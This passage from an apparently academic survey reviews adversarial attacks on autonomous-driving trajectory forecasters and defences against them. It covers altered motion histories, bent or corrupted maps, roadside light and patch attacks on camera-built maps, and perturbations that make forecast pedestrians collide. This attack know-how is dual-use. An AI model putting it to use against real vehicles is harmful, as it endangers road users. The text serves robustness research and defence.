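If an attacker moves only the middle of three consecutive positions by 0.1 metres, the acceleration changes by 2 × 0.1 / Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. With positions every 0.5 seconds, as in nuScenes, that is 0.8 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. With positions every 0.1 seconds, as in Argoverse 2, it is 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on dry tarmac. A 1-metre bound on its own allows changes of 8 m/s² in the first case and 200 m/s² in the second. To keep the change within 3 m/s², an attacker could move a single position by at most 37 centimetres at 0.5-second intervals and 1.5 centimetres at 0.1-second intervals.

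The slower sampling rate does not make the motion more feasible, because the data do not show what the car did between samples. Suppose a car is moving at 1 m/s, with recorded positions half a metre apart, and an attack moves one position 0.25 metres sideways. The implied sideways acceleration is only 2 m/s², but the car would have to turn 53 degrees in about half a metre. That requires a turning radius of roughly 0.6 metres, while an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. A limit on acceleration does not rule out such a turn, because sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature (one divided by the turning radius), and at walking pace even a very tight turn produces little of it.

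The search attack of Zhang and colleagues limits speed, acceleration and jerk as well as distance, but it computes all of them from positions 0.2 or 0.5 seconds apart. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) argues that these estimates are too coarse to show whether a car could follow the path. It also objects to taking limits from a dataset's statistics, because the highest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10. This second objection is weaker because the search attack sets its limits at three standard deviations around the average, not at the maximum, which for nuScenes gives a limit of 2.6 m/s² along the road. A more serious gap is that the attack does not limit curvature.

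### Changing the steering and the pedals

Cao and colleagues instead used a control-based attack, the kind that later appeared in the *STEP* experiments. The attack must first recover the car's original controls (acceleration and curvature) from sparse data. It adds points along straight lines between the recorded positions and calculates the acceleration and curvature at each step. It then adjusts these controls until the dense path passes close to the recorded positions and stays within a car's limits.

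The positions follow from a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel that never skid. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$, the changes over one step are

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=\Delta t\,v_t\cos\theta_t \qquad\qquad y_{t+1}-y_t=\Delta t\,v_t\sin\theta_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\Delta t\,\kappa_t v_t \qquad\qquad v_{t+1}-v_t=\Delta t\,a_t$$

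The attacker chooses only the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$. The car moves only in the direction it faces and cannot turn when its speed $v$ is zero, so its position cannot jump sideways.

The attack then runs 30 rounds of PGD on the controls, with hard limits on both. Its objective has four terms:

- the forecasting error, which the attack tries to raise;
- a collision term, which averages 1 / (1 + distance) over the other road users and so discourages paths that run close to them;
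- a term for distance from the original path, with a tolerance of 1 metre;
- a term for exceeding the vehicle's physical limits.

The 1-metre tolerance can therefore be exceeded if the gain in error outweighs the penalty, whereas the search attack always stays within its 1-metre bound.

One version of the attack fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets the rest of the path change. The other fixes the car's current state, so the altered history ends at the recorded position, heading and speed. Cao and colleagues tested both against AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They also ran the search attack, both as published and in a corrected version with realistic vehicle limits and a curvature limit. The table gives average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

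| Forecaster | Clean | Search attack | Corrected search attack | AdvDO, current state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The published search attack broke the curvature limit in 9% to 14% of cases. Once Cao and colleagues corrected its limits, it had almost no effect. AdvDO, which stayed within the limits, raised ADE by 70% to 85% when it fixed only the starting state. The off-road rate for Trajectron++ with a map rose from 7.9% to 15.9%.

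Surprisingly, correcting a fault in about a tenth of the paths removed nearly all of the search attack's effect. This is probably because the search attack shrinks the whole alteration at once, so a stricter limit at one position weakens the attack at every position. And if a recorded history already breaks the new limits when checked using positions half a second apart, hardly any alteration can pass. The corrected search attack is therefore a poor measure of how forecasters cope with drivable paths. AdvDO searched among drivable paths directly and found ones that caused much larger forecast errors.

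The two AdvDO columns also differ: with the current state fixed, the attack produced only a fifth to a half of the increase it produced otherwise. This fits Gibson and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the sensitivity in these two models is to the latest position and velocity. The weaker result may still be the more informative one, because the car is exactly where it was in the recording, with the same heading and speed, so nothing prevents it from continuing as it did. Only its route to that point has changed, and the forecasts were still 15% to 32% worse.

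### Would other drivers notice?

A path can be physically possible and still be strange driving. Cao and colleagues drew 50 AdvDO paths on maps with lanes and crossings and showed them to five people with driving licences. On average, the participants judged that 2.2 of the 50 (4.4%) broke a traffic rule. The sample is small, and the participants saw no recorded paths or search-attack paths for comparison. The test also covered only traffic rules. A car that wanders within its lane breaks none, but a following driver might well keep clear of it.

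Cao and colleagues also estimated how much the altered car's behaviour would affect its neighbours' plans. For AgentFormer with a map, this measure changed by 2.33 under the search attack and by 1.34 under the stronger version of AdvDO. The Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two curves, was also larger for the search attack, at 0.249 compared with 0.143 for AdvDO. AdvDO did more damage with paths that stayed closer to the originals, so its softer distance limit does not explain its advantage.

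### Rejoining the recorded path

When AdvDO fixes only the starting state, the altered history ends somewhere the real car never was, and the recorded future then begins with a jump. Yin and colleagues built SA-Attack partly to remove it. Their attack first looks for damaging positions without physical limits, from 20 random starting points. It then has a simulated car chase them by pure pursuit, a simple steering rule in which the car always aims at a point some distance ahead. The distance is twice the scene's average speed, so the aim point is about two seconds away. The curvature the car wants is

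$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\ell}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the aim point and $\ell$ is how far the point lies to one side of the car's heading. At 10 m/s, an aim point 20 metres ahead and half a metre to the left gives a curvature of 0.0025 per metre and a sideways acceleration of 0.25 m/s². The curvature changes gradually along the path, with a limit on how quickly the simulated driver can turn the wheel. The last aim point is the car's first recorded future position, which pulls the altered path back to the real one.

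Every path SA-Attack produced kept acceleration within 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the search attack's paths needed more than 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the limit for an ordinary car. The search attack's limit for Apolloscape, 9.9 m/s², permits such paths. SA-Attack's accelerations are low largely because its simulated car travels at the scene's average speed. If the real car had been braking, the rebuilt history would lose the braking, and that alone could mislead a forecaster. Some of the 120% average rise in ADE may therefore be unrelated to the chosen positions.

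*DTP-Attack*, by contrast, argues that fixed limits trap the search in poor solutions and cannot suit both motorways and city junctions. Its search applies none and simply tries to stay close to the original path, on the assumption that this will keep the motion plausible. This works in its tests partly because both datasets have positions every 0.5 seconds. The largest alterations it reports are about 0.45 metres. Shifting one position by that much implies an acceleration of 3.6 m/s² at this spacing, but 90 m/s² with positions every 0.1 seconds. The paper also checks its paths against the vehicle model from SA-Attack before counting an attack on a predicted manoeuvre as a success, so its success rates do depend on a physical limit.

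### Constraining what happens next

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) required more than a return to the path. Their attack alters the attacking vehicle's past and future controls together, and the future motion must stay close to what the vehicle did in the recording. The vehicle must therefore be able to carry out its original manoeuvre after misleading the forecaster.

They enforce closeness with a penalty on each altered position,

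$$-\ln(d_{\max}-d)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 metres, the room a 1.7-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9 metres, and the attack shortens any step that would cross the line. For the history, $d$ is usually the distance to where the car was at the same moment. For the future, it is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may run early or late but may not leave its line. The attack can change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre at any step, and the total curvature cannot exceed 0.2 per metre, a turning radius of 5 metres.

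The test data came from a driving simulator in which 16 people turned left in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. Schumann and colleagues altered 1,024 of these turns, with positions 0.1 seconds apart. The forecaster, Trajectron++, used 1.2 seconds of history to predict the next 1.2 seconds. Each forecast began at the last moment when the oncoming vehicle could still stop before the junction. The table shows the attacks that maximised ADE, all with the same-moment limit on the history.

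| What the attack changed | ADE (m) | Largest shift in the history (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average curvature (per m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | – | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| Positions, distance limit only | 4.045 | 0.770 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Positions, search attack | 3.073 | 0.714 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| Controls of the history | 1.030 | 0.841 | 1.66 | 0.006 |
| Controls of the history and the future | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

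The paths in the second and third rows are impossible to drive. An average acceleration of 50 m/s² is five times that of gravity, and a curvature of 20 per metre is a turning radius of 5 centimetres. Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the error researchers usually attribute to weak forecasters comes from inputs that no car could produce. In this experiment, changing positions directly raised ADE about four times as much as attacking through the controls, even though the control attack moved the car slightly further.

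The comparison puts the search attack at a disadvantage, as Schumann and colleagues partly acknowledge. The attack takes its limits from the data, and the simulator data include several crashes, with accelerations and curvatures far outside normal driving. The positions are also only 0.1 seconds apart, so small shifts in them produce very large accelerations. Cao and colleagues tested the same attack on nuScenes, where positions are 0.5 seconds apart, and found curvature violations in about a tenth of its paths.

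The last row also understates the worst case, because other attacks in the same experiment did more damage under the same limits. When Schumann and colleagues set the attack to maximise FDE, it found alterations of up to 0.459 metres and produced an ADE of 0.581 metres, more than double the 0.250 metres from the attack that aimed for ADE directly. An attack designed to make the forecaster predict a collision also produced a higher ADE, 0.295 metres. The search for the highest ADE therefore missed the true worst case in its 100 rounds, and the worst drivable alteration is at least twice as harmful as the one it found.

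Under every attack, at most 2.1% of forecasts had the turning car colliding with the oncoming vehicle, compared with 1.5% without an attack, so the errors caused few false alarms. The distances are also all small because the forecasts cover only 1.2 seconds. These figures come from one manoeuvre and one model, and they do not contradict the larger ones from AdvDO and SA-Attack, because the same mistake about speed or direction would grow over the six seconds that nuScenes studies forecast.

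### The same limits on other data

A follow-up shows how much depends on the model and the data. In their 2026 paper on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues ran this kind of attack on Trajectron++ and ADAPT, with the simulator turns and with the rounD roundabout recordings. ADE in metres, without any defence, was:

| Forecaster and data | Clean | 0.25 m bound | 0.5 m bound | 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
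| Trajectron++, simulator | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, simulator | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On rounD, a quarter-metre alteration raised the error of Trajectron++ 43-fold, while ADAPT hardly reacted. Physical limits therefore do not make attacks harmless in general. But Trajectron++'s error jumps to almost 5 metres at the smallest bound and then rises slowly. A similar jump in the *STEP* experiments on the same recordings may have come from rebuilding the histories with a vehicle model.

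One defence in the 2026 paper passes histories through a vehicle model with random noise added. With this defence, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.533 metres on unattacked rounD scenes. If rebuilding alone caused the failure, the error should have been much higher. But the defence averages 20 forecasts, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel, and the result is at best suggestive evidence against the rebuilding explanation.

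### A fault in the model, or a different story?

Even if an attack passes all of these checks, it may still be unclear whether the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver steers left with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². After 0.45 seconds the car is 0.2 metres from its original line and moving left at 0.9 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast made at that moment puts the car 5.6 metres to the left of that line six seconds later. But the driver then steers back just as firmly, so the drift stops 0.4 metres from the line and the car returns to its lane.

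The altered path is drivable, the car never strays far, and it could still follow its recorded future. The forecast is wrong by more than a lane width. But 0.9 m/s is also the average sideways speed of a car that crosses a 3.7-metre lane in four seconds, so a careful human driver would probably have expected a lane change too.

Cao and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, writing that a large alteration makes it hard to tell a vulnerable model from "more fundamental changes to the meaning of the history". Schumann and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper. They argue that if an attack leaves the future unconstrained, the recorded future "no longer has any connection" to the altered past, so comparing the forecast with the recorded future gives no information about robustness. On this view, many of the large errors reported in the literature are partly due to how the forecasts were scored.

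The opposing argument starts from the attacker, who in Zhang and colleagues' scenario chooses both the approach and what comes after it. If the attacker's car looks as if it will change lane and then goes straight on, the ego vehicle brakes for nothing, and it makes no difference to a following driver whether a human would also have been fooled. Zhang and colleagues set the 1-metre bound partly to preserve the original driving behaviour, reasoning that a car that stays in its lane has not changed its manoeuvre. Drivers also drift and correct themselves without ill intent. Hagenus and colleagues separate adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes that obey vehicle physics and reflect normal driving. A forecaster that predicts a lane change from every such correction lacks natural robustness, whether or not the driver means harm.

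Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify whether they are measuring danger to the ego vehicle or the quality of the forecaster. The danger depends on what the attacking car does next, so the recorded future is the right reference as long as the car can still follow it. The forecaster's quality depends on whether its predictions were reasonable given the history, and a single recorded future is a poor test of that, even without an attacker.

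Researchers have proposed several ways to score the second. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, a study of pedestrian forecasting, define two kinds of robustness for alterations of up to $r$ at any position. A model has label robustness if every forecast it gives on an altered input stays within a distance $s$ of the recorded future. It has pure robustness if every such forecast stays within $s$ of some forecast the model gave on the original input. In symbols, with $g$ for the model, $X$ for the original input and $D$ for ADE, the condition for each forecast $Y$ on an altered input is

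$$D(Y,Y_{\text{recorded}})\le s \qquad\text{or}\qquad D(Y,\hat Y)\le s \ \text{ for some } \hat Y\in g(X)$$

Pure robustness needs no recorded future, so it doesn't matter if the altered history would no longer lead to that future. But a model that ignored the history and always gave the same forecast would pass. The definition also ignores probabilities. If an attack raises the predicted chance of a left turn from 5% to 95%, every new forecast still has a close match among the old ones, so the model counts as robust even if the planner brakes in response. Neither definition limits the alterations to paths a car could drive. This limit matters less for pedestrians, who can step sideways.

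The *reachability* test of Schumann and colleagues rules out futures that the car could no longer follow. It accepts the drift in the example above because the car can return to its lane. The test therefore establishes that the recorded future was possible, but not whether it was likely. One version of AdvDO fixes the car's current state, which is stricter. This would exclude the drift, because the car is moving sideways at the moment of the forecast and was not in the recording.

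*CausalAgents* (2022) avoids the question by making only changes that should not affect the correct forecast. Human labellers mark which road users matter in a scene, and researchers can then alter the others. If the forecast shifts, the model is at fault. The approach depends on the labellers' judgement, and it cannot help with the attacking vehicle's own history, the input that attacks exploit most.

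A direct test would be to show people the altered history and ask where the car will go. None of the studies above did this, and Cao and colleagues' five drivers looked only for broken rules. The answer would affect the choice of remedy. If people also expect the lane change, retraining cannot teach the forecaster to detect the deception, and the ego vehicle has to be protected by a planner that responds to an uncertain drift by easing off instead of braking hard. If people expect the car to carry on, better training or filtering could correct the forecaster's error.

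## Tests that change the road or the map

When an attack alters a car's history, it can be hard to tell whether the forecaster made a mistake or the car looked as if it would change lanes. Changing the road instead removes most of that doubt. If the road ahead bends left, the car will almost certainly follow it, so a forecast that goes straight off the road is wrong.

Researchers have changed the map input in two ways. Some reshape the road itself, so the map is still accurate and the forecast should follow the new shape. Others corrupt the map data but leave the road as it was, so the forecast should barely change.

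### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, introduced the main test with reshaped roads, now known as Scene Attack. It starts from a recorded scene, turned so that the car sits at the origin and faces along the x axis. It then moves every point on the map sideways:

$$(x,\;y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\;y+f(x-5))$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative values, so the road does not change until 5 metres ahead of the car. It takes one of three shapes:

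- A smooth turn follows $f(u)=\alpha_2u^{\alpha_3}$ for the first $\alpha_1$ metres and then continues in a straight line at the angle it has reached.
- A double turn adds the opposite turn a set distance later, so the road shifts sideways and runs on parallel to its old course.
- A ripple follows $f(u)=\gamma_1(1-\cos 2\pi\gamma_2u)$, which gives a winding road.

In one of their examples, $\alpha_1$ = 10, $\alpha_2$ = 0.002 and $\alpha_3$ = 3, so the road moves 2 metres sideways over the first 10 metres of the turn and then continues at 31 degrees to its original direction.

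A car going too fast could not take such a bend, so the method computes the highest speed at which the tyres would hold,

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}$$

where $R$ is the tightest radius on the new road, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set at 0.7. The example has a tightest radius of about 12.7 metres, which gives 9.3 m/s, or 34 km/h. If the recorded car was faster than that, the method slows its whole history down. This makes the scene possible, though not always typical. The limit allows a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², which few drivers would choose, and the altered history shows no braking for the bend.

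For each scene and each forecaster, Bahari and colleagues tried 60 settings and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. They used the first Argoverse dataset, with two seconds of history and a three-second forecast. The table shows the off-road rate, counting one forecast per scene.

| Forecaster | Original roads | Smooth turns | Double turns | Ripples | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
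| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row comes from a model with no learning, which steers a simulated car along the centre of its lane. It never left the road, so the bends were drivable at the speeds in the histories. The learned models did badly even though the scoring favoured two of them, DATF and WIMP. Those two give no probabilities, so Bahari and colleagues scored whichever of each model's predicted paths came closest to the true one.

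The 66% for LaneGCN comes from a search for the worst of 60 roads, so it does not estimate how often the model fails on an ordinary bend. Its off-road rate was 8% with the gentlest curves and rose steadily as the curves became sharper. In the scenes where it failed, about a third of the forecast points were off the road, or roughly one second of the three-second forecast. However, the dataset includes stationary cars, and hardly any road makes the model fail on those. Without such trivial scenes, the 66% rises to 81%.

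### Do such roads exist?

Bahari and colleagues searched for real roads shaped like those in their generated scenes. They took 20,000 random map squares, 200 metres on a side, from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico) and used LaneGCN's map encoder to find the ten most similar to a generated scene. In all four places, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some of these locations and stayed on it at others. These failures can therefore happen on real roads, but Bahari and colleagues did not report how often they did. Using the tested model's own encoder to measure similarity is also questionable, since it may group roads by features that a person would not notice.

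The Scene Attack paper suggests that the models may fail because they rely too much on a car's past motion. In most of the training data, that motion shows where the car will go, since a car in the middle of a bend is already turning and a car on a straight road is not. The model therefore has little need to learn to use the map. Scene Attack puts a bend just ahead of a car that has not begun to turn, so only the map shows that the car will have to.

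Retraining LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and generated scenes cut its off-road rate from 66% to 46% and the share of forecast points off the road from 23% to 14%, which Bahari and colleagues report as reductions of 30% to 40%. The error on original scenes stayed the same, at 1.35 metres for ADE and 2.98 metres for FDE. But the retrained model's forecasts still left the road in almost half the scenes, and the test roads came from the same three families of curve as the extra training data.

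### Forecasters that are made to stay on the road

Later work has tried to do better by changing the training objective or the form of the output. Most forecasters produce several paths, but training corrects only the one closest to the recorded future, so the others can run off the road without penalty. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) adds an off-road loss that penalises every path in proportion to how far it strays outside the drivable area. Two further losses penalise driving against the traffic and reward variety among the paths.

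They tested two forecasters, Wayformer and AutoBots, on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their abstract gives an average reduction of 37% in off-road error under Scene Attack. That figure matches the average you get by picking the better of two training recipes for each combination of model and dataset. The average reduction is 30% with the off-road loss alone and 26% with all three losses. Off-road error here is a distance penalty, so these percentages are not comparable with the off-road rates above. In all four combinations, the improved model still had a larger off-road error under attack than the original model had without an attack.

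*Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) changes the coordinates instead. Its wrapper describes every position by its distance along a lane's centreline and its offset to the side, known as Frenet coordinates. A bent lane becomes a straight line in these coordinates, so a model that simply extends a car's motion will follow the bend. The wrapper finds each centreline the car could take. For each one, it converts the scene, runs the unchanged forecaster and converts the results back to ordinary coordinates.

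The table gives their results on double turns. Off-road probability is the total probability that a model assigns to paths with at least one point off the road. A miss means the most probable path ends more than 2 metres from the expected end point.

| Forecaster | minADE, original roads (m) | minADE, double turns (m) | Off-road probability | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.65 | 2.37 | 63.9% | 94.4% |
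| LaneGCN without the history | 0.98 | 3.15 | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| LaneGCN with the wrapper | 0.74 | 0.99 | 3.5% | 70.3% |
| Constant acceleration | 2.66 | 4.07 | 57.6% | – |
| Constant acceleration with the wrapper | 2.41 | 2.18 | 1.1% | – |

The second row suggests that reliance on the history, which Bahari and colleagues offered as an explanation, is not the whole problem. If it were, a model trained without the history should have learned to use the map, but that model left the road slightly more often. Hiding the history in half of the training examples did not help much either.

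Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, built the road limit into the output. Their method first uses the map to find the left and right boundaries of every direction the car may legally take, up to six in all. For each pair of boundary points $l$ and $r$, the network chooses only a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which places the path at

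$$p=w\,l+(1-w)\,r$$

No choice of $w$ can put $p$ outside the boundaries. The network also predicts accelerations, and a simulated car follows the path using pure pursuit, the steering rule that SA-Attack used.

Abouelazm and colleagues applied Scene Attack to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, with 18 strengths of each kind of curve. For HPTR, a transformer newer than LaneGCN, 66% of the trajectories had at least one point off the road. For HPTR with boundaries, only 1.0% did, which they attribute to small errors in smoothing the boundary lines. Adding boundaries made HPTR somewhat less accurate on ordinary roads, where minADE rose from 0.88 to 0.95 metres and the miss rate from 26% to 30%.

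### Staying on the road without reading it

These are large improvements, but the off-road rate is a weak test of a model that cannot easily leave the road. In Hallgarten and colleagues' table, even a constant-acceleration rule, which involves no learning, almost never left the road when used with the wrapper. The wrapper supplied the shape of the road, so the forecaster only had to predict how far along it the car would travel.

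The wrapper helps less with the harder part of forecasting, which is predicting which branch the car will take, which lane it will use and how fast it will go. With the wrapper, LaneGCN's most probable path still missed in 70% of the double turns and 86% of the smooth turns, compared with 54% on original roads. Some of those misses may come from the test itself, because no real car drove the altered roads. Hallgarten and colleagues made the expected path by bending the recorded one along with the road and slowing it where necessary.

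Abouelazm and colleagues also tested left U-turns, which were absent from the training data. The boundaries reduced minFDE from 20.19 to 3.84 metres, but the miss rate was 100% with and without them. Even the best of the six predicted paths always ended more than 2 metres from where the car did.

Hallgarten and colleagues interpret their results as showing more than lane-following. In one scene the wrapper had found only the centreline going straight on, but the forecaster still predicted a right turn, so the network does use some of the map beyond the lane it is given. On the evidence so far, though, a road constraint mostly corrects the output. That is still useful, since a planner benefits from a plausible forecast however the model produced it. But the constraint keeps the forecast on the road as mapped, so its guarantee depends on the map being accurate.

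### Corrupting the map while the road stays the same

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, consider an attacker who can modify the map on the server before the vehicle downloads it. They point out that driving a crafted path is dangerous for the attacker, whereas this attack needs nobody on the road. The attacker does need access to the server, and must either have the forecaster's parameters or be able to query the forecaster.

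They attacked four models on the nuScenes validation set. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as an image seen from above, with one layer for each kind of feature. PGP and LaPred receive lanes as lists of points. The attacks took three forms:

- The continuous attack used PGD to change every pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or to move every lane point by up to 1 metre in each coordinate.
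- The binary attack flipped up to 50 of the image's 10,000 pixels between 0 and 1.
- The black-box attack used particle swarm optimisation to place two small patches on the image or to move the lane points.

The table shows minADE in metres over ten forecasts.

| Forecaster | Map format | Clean | Continuous | Binary | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
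| AgentFormer | Image | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | Lane points | 0.94 | 1.61 | – | 1.26 |
| LaPred | Lane points | 1.22 | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |

Zheng and colleagues report that the attacks increased error by 29% to 110%, averaged over the attack types for each model. The low figure is for LaPred's ADE and the high figure is for PGP's FDE. Since minADE counts only the best of ten paths, an increase means that the attack pushed all ten away from the true path, which makes these results more serious than the same percentages for a single path.

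The continuous attack on images is the most damaging and the least realistic. Zheng and colleagues note that map images usually hold only zeros and ones, so a change of 0.03 would be lost when the server saved the file in that format. An attacker would have to make the change inside the vehicle, after the software had loaded the map. The binary attack would survive storage, and it raised the ADE of the two image models by 46% and 59%.

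Gibson and colleagues also altered the map images given to Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, using a one-step attack related to PGD. A change of 0.01 per pixel raised the median error by about 17% in both models, and a change of 0.1 raised it by 162% and 112%. In one scene, a change of 0.025, too faint to see, raised Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 to 4.79 metres. They also showed that a much stronger map perturbation could make a planner stop the car suddenly.

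Forecasters can predict a straight path where the road bends, yet make large errors when a few pixels in their map input change. The experiments used different models, but these results can be consistent. A bend changes the map in a way that means something to a driver, and a model that relies on motion may respond to it too weakly. PGD searches for whatever change moves the output most, and that change need not look like a road. A forecaster can therefore be sensitive to its map input without having learned to use it well.

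### Two defences for map data

For image maps, Zheng and colleagues cleaned the input with a 3 × 3 pixel filter that removes specks and fills small gaps. Most real features on the map are larger than that and survive. For lane points, they smoothed each lane along its length, on the reasoning that real lanes are already smooth. They tested both on ten scenes:

| Forecaster | Defence | Clean ADE / FDE (m) | Attacked ADE / FDE (m) | Attacked, with defence (m) |
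|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Filter | 1.31 / 2.64 | 2.05 / 5.02 | 1.32 / 2.75 |
| AgentFormer | Filter | 2.21 / 5.13 | 3.72 / 9.31 | 2.23 / 5.27 |
| PGP | Smoothing | 0.80 / 1.23 | 1.35 / 3.05 | 1.12 / 2.36 |
| LaPred | Smoothing | 1.10 / 2.04 | 1.71 / 3.93 | 1.01 / 3.28 |

The filter removed nearly all of the damage, but the figures are for the continuous attack, whose faint changes are the easiest to filter out. Zheng and colleagues write that the filter also works against their black-box attack, but they give no figures. That attack's patches could be as large as 6 × 6 pixels, and a 3 × 3 filter should leave a patch of that size largely intact. The team also did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and designed the changes to pass through it.

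Smoothing was less effective, leaving PGP's final error at almost twice its clean value. A smoother can remove zigzags, but it would not correct a whole lane shifted sideways by a metre, because the shifted lane is still smooth. Tests on LaPred give some evidence that smoothing inside the network also helps. Its map encoder begins with a layer that combines neighbouring lane points, and when Zheng and colleagues removed that layer and retrained the model, the attack raised ADE by 108%, compared with 55% for the original model.

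### A good map protects, and a bad one misleads

When attacks altered the motion history, Trajectron++ was more accurate with a map than without one, and Zhang and colleagues recommend giving forecasting models map information. An attacker who could alter both the history and the map might remove that advantage, but none of these studies tested such an attack.

Results conflict on whether a corrupted map is worse than no map. Zheng and colleagues' strongest attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ by 87%. Removing the map roughly doubled the model's clean error in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but raised it by only 12% in the AdvDO experiments. If the smaller figure is more accurate, ignoring a suspect map would give better forecasts than using it.

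Attackers may not need access to a map server, because many newer systems build a local map from the vehicle's own cameras as it drives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that such systems tend to draw roads as symmetrical and, at forks, often replace the branching edge with a straight one. They triggered this error with a torch or a printed patch at the roadside, in nuScenes scenes and on a test vehicle. On nuScenes, up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable, and up to 27% of planned paths crossed the real road boundary. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TwinIR*, used one or two near-infrared lamps, which cameras detect but people barely see, and caused more planning failures than a single visible light did.

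Those figures describe the ego vehicle's map and route, but forecasts of other road users should also get worse. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) explains that most forecasters treat the map as certain, so if the mapping system wrongly draws a sharp turn, the forecast could follow it and be "confident yet incorrect". Lou and colleagues add that some companies merge the maps from many vehicles into a shared one, so an error made at one roadside could spread to the whole fleet.

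The forecasters that did best on Scene Attack may be the most vulnerable to errors in the map. A model that can place a car only between the mapped boundaries will follow a false bend just as it would a real one. LaneGCN, which predicted that cars would go straight in most of the bent scenes, might ignore a false bend. Neither Hallgarten and colleagues nor Abouelazm and colleagues tested their methods on an incorrect map.

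## Tests of how forecasters react to surrounding people and vehicles

Most forecasters take in the histories of nearby people and vehicles, as well as the road user's own history and the map. Researchers hope that a model trained on enough crowds or traffic will learn how road users react to one another, especially how they avoid collisions. The names of Social-LSTM, Social-GAN and Social-Attention reflect this aim. A low ADE is poor evidence that a model has learned these reactions, because most people in most recordings just keep walking, and a model that ignored everyone else would still score well. Researchers have therefore used more direct tests. Some search for small input changes that make forecast paths collide, and others delete road users from a scene and check whether the forecast changes.

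### Making forecast paths collide

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, attacked six pedestrian forecasters. Their socially-attended attack changes only one person's history, moving each position by at most 0.2 metres, which is less than the average error the researchers cite for methods that locate people. The attack succeeds if the model then forecasts that person within 0.2 metres of someone else at the same moment. People rarely walk into one another, so the researchers treat a forecast collision as a sign that the model has not learned how people avoid each other.

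The attacker has to decide whom to collide with, and when. With five neighbours and a forecast of 12 steps, there are 60 possible targets. Write $d_{j,t}$ for the forecast distance between the altered person and neighbour $j$ at step $t$. The simplest version of the attack reduces all of these distances together and wastes effort on people who are far away. The hard-attention version works only on the smallest distance. The soft-attention version gives every target a weight $w_{j,t}$ and adjusts the weights $W$ along with the alteration $R$:

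$$\min_{R,W}\ \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh(d_{j,t})+0.1\lVert R\rVert-0.5\lVert W\rVert \quad\text{with } w_{j,t}\ge 0,\ \sum_{j,t}w_{j,t}=1$$

The tanh function levels off after about two metres, so distant people have little effect on the optimization. The second term keeps the alteration small, and the third rewards putting all the weight on one target. PGD runs for up to 100 iterations and stops at the first collision.

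The choice of target greatly affected the results. On D-Pool, a model that combines the relative positions and velocities of neighbours, the simplest version of the attack caused collisions in 44.7% of cases with an average shift of 18 centimetres. The hard-attention attack reached 84.8% and the soft-attention attack 88.0%, both with shifts of about 4 centimetres. Random noise averaging 20 centimetres produced collisions in 17.6% of cases, compared with 7.3% on the original histories. The table gives the results of the soft-attention attack on all six models.

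| Forecaster | Collisions, original histories | Collisions, attacked | Average shift per position (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 |
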